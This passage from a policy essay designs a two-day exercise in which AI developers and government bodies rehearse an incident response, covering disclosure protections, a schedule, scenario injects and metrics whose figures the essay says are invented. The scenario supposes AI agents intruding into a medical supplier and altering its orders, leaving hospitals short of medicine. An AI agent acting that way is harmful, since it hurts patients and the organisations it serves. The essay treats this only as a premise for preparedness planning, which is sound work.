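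Even with these protections, an engineer may still fear that a regulator will use an admission against the company. The public bodies could agree in writing not to use statements made for the exercise as evidence against the speaker's organisation, or pass them to enforcement staff. The agreement would not cover deliberate lies or an immediate danger to people. Aviation has a similar arrangement in the United States, where pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration cannot use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

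The rule could make a large difference even if its protection is incomplete. In the disclosure game where a silent rival gets 3 points, an expected fine of 0.7 points for an admission means that a developer has to be more than 90 per cent sure its rival will also disclose. If the rule lowers the expected fine to 0.1 points, being just over 70 per cent sure is enough. But the rule binds only the bodies that sign it. A promise by New York's reporting office wouldn't stop California's attorney general, and neither office could stop a customer from suing.

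If an exercise involves classified information, a small group of people with security clearances should meet separately from the open group. They could hear why a repair is unsafe, then tell the open group only to use a different one. Clearances can take months, and participants might move awkward subjects into the closed meetings. The public report should at least give the number of items discussed there, and an evaluator with a clearance should check that each one had to be kept out of the open group.

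### Could protection shield misconduct?

A well-written rule protects only what participants say in an exercise, not the underlying facts. Without that limit, a company could disclose its worst failure in an exercise and later claim that the evidence was protected, and critics would be right to reject the rule. If a developer says that an alarm failed in March, the regulator can't quote the remark, but it can use the alarm's log if it obtains the log through an ordinary inspection, a whistleblower or a compulsory report. The 2002 act applies the same principle to information that the government obtains independently.

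It would still be hard to show where the regulator got the idea to ask for the log. Before the exercise, the regulator could give a third party a sealed list of its open inquiries, and it could send staff who don't work on enforcement to take part. Even so, some misconduct may go unpunished because an investigator never hears about the alarm. That seems acceptable only if the developer fixes the problem, so the protection could end for any weakness that the developer agreed to repair but didn't repair by the deadline. Cautious lawyers would ask for later deadlines, and the evaluators would have to judge whether these were reasonable.

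### A two-day design

The following design and all its numbers are invented. In April 2027, three developers meet a state reporting office, a federal consumer protection regulator, a cyber-defence agency and a criminal investigation agency. Each sends four people. The exercise has one public objective, the four-hour call described above, and the participants have agreed in writing to two unannounced tests.

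| Time | Activity | Who sees the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 9:00 | Teams confirm the rules and who can commit each organisation | Everyone |
| Day 1, 9:30 to 15:30 | Injects 1 to 4, which teams answer in separate rooms; test calls to the numbers they give | Organiser and evaluators |
| Day 1, evening | Organiser combines the answers and looks for mismatches | Organiser and evaluators |
| Day 2, 9:00 | Private notes on assumptions that failed | The team concerned |
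| Day 2, 10:00 to 12:30 | Inject 5 and revised answers | Organiser; everyone hears the types of mismatch |
| Day 2, 13:30 | Inject 6 | Cleared group; everyone hears the resulting instruction |
| Day 2, 14:30 to 17:00 | Executives agree on corrective actions, owners and dates | Everyone |

The injects describe the consequences of an intrusion but not how the agent got in. This avoids giving attackers instructions and keeps the engineers from losing time to arguments about whether the method would work. However, it also means the exercise can't test whether a developer would detect the intrusion, which needs a separate technical test.

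| Inject | Consequence | First recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A medical supplier finds that unknown AI agents have altered its orders | All teams |
| 2 | Two hospitals are running out of a medicine, and each developer privately learns that one of its agents was involved | Each developer separately |
| 3 | A warning about the problem has been unread in a public mailbox for five days | State reporting office |
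| 4 | All three developers need the same investigators, who can take one case at a time | Developers |
| 5 | The developers' precautions leave eight hospitals without their usual model or its backup | All teams |
| 6 | The agreed repair turns out to be unsafe for a secret reason | The two security agencies |

The second inject puts the developers in the disclosure game, because each must decide whether to share a message without knowing that the others have received it too. The third tests whether an overseer will admit its own lapse, a warning that the state office left unread. If the office hides this while expecting the companies to be open, the evaluators should report that too.

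Suppose the three developers say they would give first notice 20, 31 and 46 hours after confirming their agents' involvement, while the cyber-defence agency has assumed four hours. All three also plan to have investigators at work by hour 12. If they all call the same team at hour 6 and each case takes 24 hours, the team starts the three cases at hours 6, 30 and 54, so two of the plans fail.

Overnight, the organiser also discovers that developers A and C would both switch off their models for 48 hours as a precaution. Eight hospitals that use A's model and keep C's as a backup would lose both. In the second round, A offers to keep a restricted service running for hospitals while C switches off. The cyber-defence agency makes the request, and the developers answer the organiser separately, without negotiating with each other. A competition lawyer still has to check the arrangement, because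 rivals can make an illegal agreement through an intermediary.

By the end of the second day, the evaluators have found 18 mismatches and the executives have accepted 24 corrective actions. One company agrees that by 30 June it will let its duty engineer send a first notice without a lawyer's approval. The state office agrees to replace its mailbox with a staffed phone line. In October the same organisations return for another exercise, with altered events, different victims and at least one problem that nobody practised in April.

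### Measuring the result

The organiser has to set the measures before April. The time to first notice runs from when the developer confirms that its agent was involved to when a person at the affected organisation acknowledges the message. A mismatch counts as closed only if it doesn't return in October. The unannounced tests take place on one weekend in March and another in September, and the developers know only the month.

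| Measure | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours to first notice, as stated in the exercise | 31 | 7 |
| Slowest developer's stated hours | 46 | 30 |
| Median hours to first notice in an unannounced test | 38 | 9 |
| April mismatches closed | — | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| New mismatches found | — | 5 |
| Corrective actions done on time | — | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Actions done on time that also passed an evaluator's test | — | 15 of 24 (63%) |

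This result is good, though incomplete. The median has fallen by 24 hours, but one developer still needs 30 hours, and all three miss the four-hour target if their stated times are 5, 7 and 30 hours. The unannounced tests are the most convincing part of the table because the improvement also appears when nobody has prepared.

Another exercise might report that first notice fell from 31 hours to two, and that participants closed all 18 mismatches and finished all 24 actions on time. These figures are better, but a reader should trust them less until the organiser explains how it got them. The clock may have started at a different point. A company that sends a notice at hour 26 can claim two hours by counting from its lawyers' approval at hour 24. The 24 actions may have been seminars, and the October events may have repeated those in April. An unannounced test that took 26 hours would settle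 most of these doubts.

A real improvement may still have a cause other than the exercise. New York's reporting duty starts in January 2027, so developers may hire more duty staff whether or not they attend. The evaluators could also time something the exercise doesn't cover, such as replies to routine inquiries from a foreign regulator. If reply times fell from 40 hours to 10 over the same months, extra staff would be a likely explanation for both gains. If they stayed near 40 hours while first notices became much faster, the exercise would be a more likely explanation, although three developers are too few to be certain.
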